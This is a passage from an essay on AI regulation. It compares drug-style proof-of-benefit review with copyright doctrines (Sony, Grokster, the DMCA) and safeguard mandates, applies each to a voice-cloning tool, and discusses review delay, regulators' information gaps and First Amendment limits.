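Requiring proof of benefit, as this model does, is also easiest to justify when users can't judge the benefit themselves, as with a medical or teaching tool, or when other people bear the harm. For example, patients can't tell by taking a pill whether it lowers their risk of a stroke in ten years, so it makes sense to require a trial. But people who make a funny video know at once whether they enjoyed it, so a regulator would learn nothing useful from requiring a trial.

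A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so approving each one separately would be unworkable. A regulator could instead require proof only for capabilities above a threshold, such as detailed help with virology, and not for help with recipes or spreadsheets.

### The copyright model: show a lawful use

American copyright law starts from the opposite presumption. Film studios sued to hold Sony responsible for people who copied television programs with its video recorders. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial non-infringing uses, such as recording a program to watch later. Sony didn't have to show that these uses were worth more than the studios' losses.

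That test protects inventions whose best uses nobody has discovered yet, since a product only has to be capable of them. But an AI capability would pass it very easily. Even Grok's photo editor would probably pass, because more than a million of the pictures it made on X were not sexualized. The court was also judging a whole machine, so a company could pass the test by selling a harmful feature together with a useful one, which is another form of the bundled claim.

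The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits tools for breaking the digital locks on films and music if they are designed primarily for that purpose, have only limited commercial value otherwise, or are marketed for it. Applied to AI, the same test would prohibit an app that advertises "undress anyone", but probably not a general editor that does the same thing without advertising it.

The Supreme Court narrowed that gap in 2005 in *MGM v. Grokster*, a case about file-sharing software. It held that a company that promotes its product for copyright infringement is liable even if the product also has lawful uses. The court treated Grokster's failure to develop filters as further evidence of its intentions, but said that this failure alone would not have made the company liable. Under the EU's nudification ban, a company can be liable for missing safeguards alone.

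The table applies each approach to the same voice cloner. The copyright and nudification rules don't cover voice fraud, so their rows show what similar rules for impersonation would mean.

| Approach | What decides the case | Who has to prove it, and when | Likely result for a voice cloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Does it help for this stated use? | The developer, before release | Approval for patients, and a separate application for brand voices |
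| Substantial lawful use | Could people use it lawfully to a substantial extent? | The injured person carries the main burden, after release | Lawful, even with only a tick-box for consent |
| Primary purpose | Did the company design or market it mainly for impersonation? | The injured person or a prosecutor, after release | Lawful, unless the company advertises it for deception |
| Required safeguards | Does it prevent copying without consent? | The developer must have safeguards at launch, and a regulator can check them | A tick-box probably fails, and recorded consent might pass |

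### Cost and delay

Critics of the drug model usually object that it would stop useful products, and the voice-cloning estimate gives this some support. In that estimate, vetted cloning with an exception for patients produced a gain of about $4.6 million a year. A drug-style trial that cost $20 million would use up more than four years of that gain. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months, and a wait that long would cost a further $3.8 million. A company might reasonably decide not to seek approval, which would leave those patients without the product.

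The same wait would have saved about $3 million if the company had applied to open cloning to everyone, because that option did more harm than good. Since delay forfeits the benefits of good releases but prevents the harm from bad ones, its overall value depends on how many of each there would be and how well the review distinguishes them. A regulator could also scale the test to the stakes. For a product worth a few million dollars a year, a modest comparison of copied and preset voices may be enough. Patients could have access through clinics during the test, much as some seriously ill people can get experimental drugs.

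Delay is also a problem in AI because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. By the time a ten-month review of one company's hosted model ended, anyone could be able to download an equivalent, unless the same rule applied to people who publish weights. Copyright's approach avoids the wait because courts act after release, but they can't recall published weights.

### What regulators know

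Companies know their models much better than officials do, and a regulator that depends on their tests may approve a model based on whichever results the company chooses to show. Drug regulators face the same problem. They deal with it by setting requirements for trials, employing specialists who reanalyze the data, and charging companies fees that help pay for the work. Assessors embedded in AI companies could give a regulator some of the knowledge those companies have, provided the assessors are allowed to report to it without the company's permission.

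Newman and colleagues think the imbalance is a reason for more outside control. They point out that governments don't let food and drug companies be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want governments, universities and civil society to help set the limits for AI. They doubt that industry groups can set those limits independently while the leading developers provide nearly all of their money. Their proposal concerns risk, but the argument applies at least as well to benefit, because a company has some reason to fear being wrong about a disaster but rarely suffers for exaggerating a benefit.

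An official who has never built a model can check whether a trial had a comparison group or whether the company counted downloads as benefits. These checks require training in statistics and economics more than knowledge of neural networks.

### Protected speech

In the United States, a rule that required permission to release a text, image or video generator would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that where a state required cinemas to submit films to a censor, the censor had to act quickly, go to court to block a film and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company instead, so a benefit test copied from it would fit poorly with tools whose main product is expression.

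The law is unsettled on whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights seem less like speech because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, but researchers do study them and publish what they find.

The free-speech objection is much weaker for some capabilities. Finding and exploiting flaws in a hospital's network is mostly conduct rather than speech, and the Constitution doesn't protect fraud just because it is committed with words. Governments also have more freedom to regulate what a company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission already requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. If a company advertises that its AI tutor raises test scores, officials can ask for the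 evidence without deciding whether the company may release the tutor.
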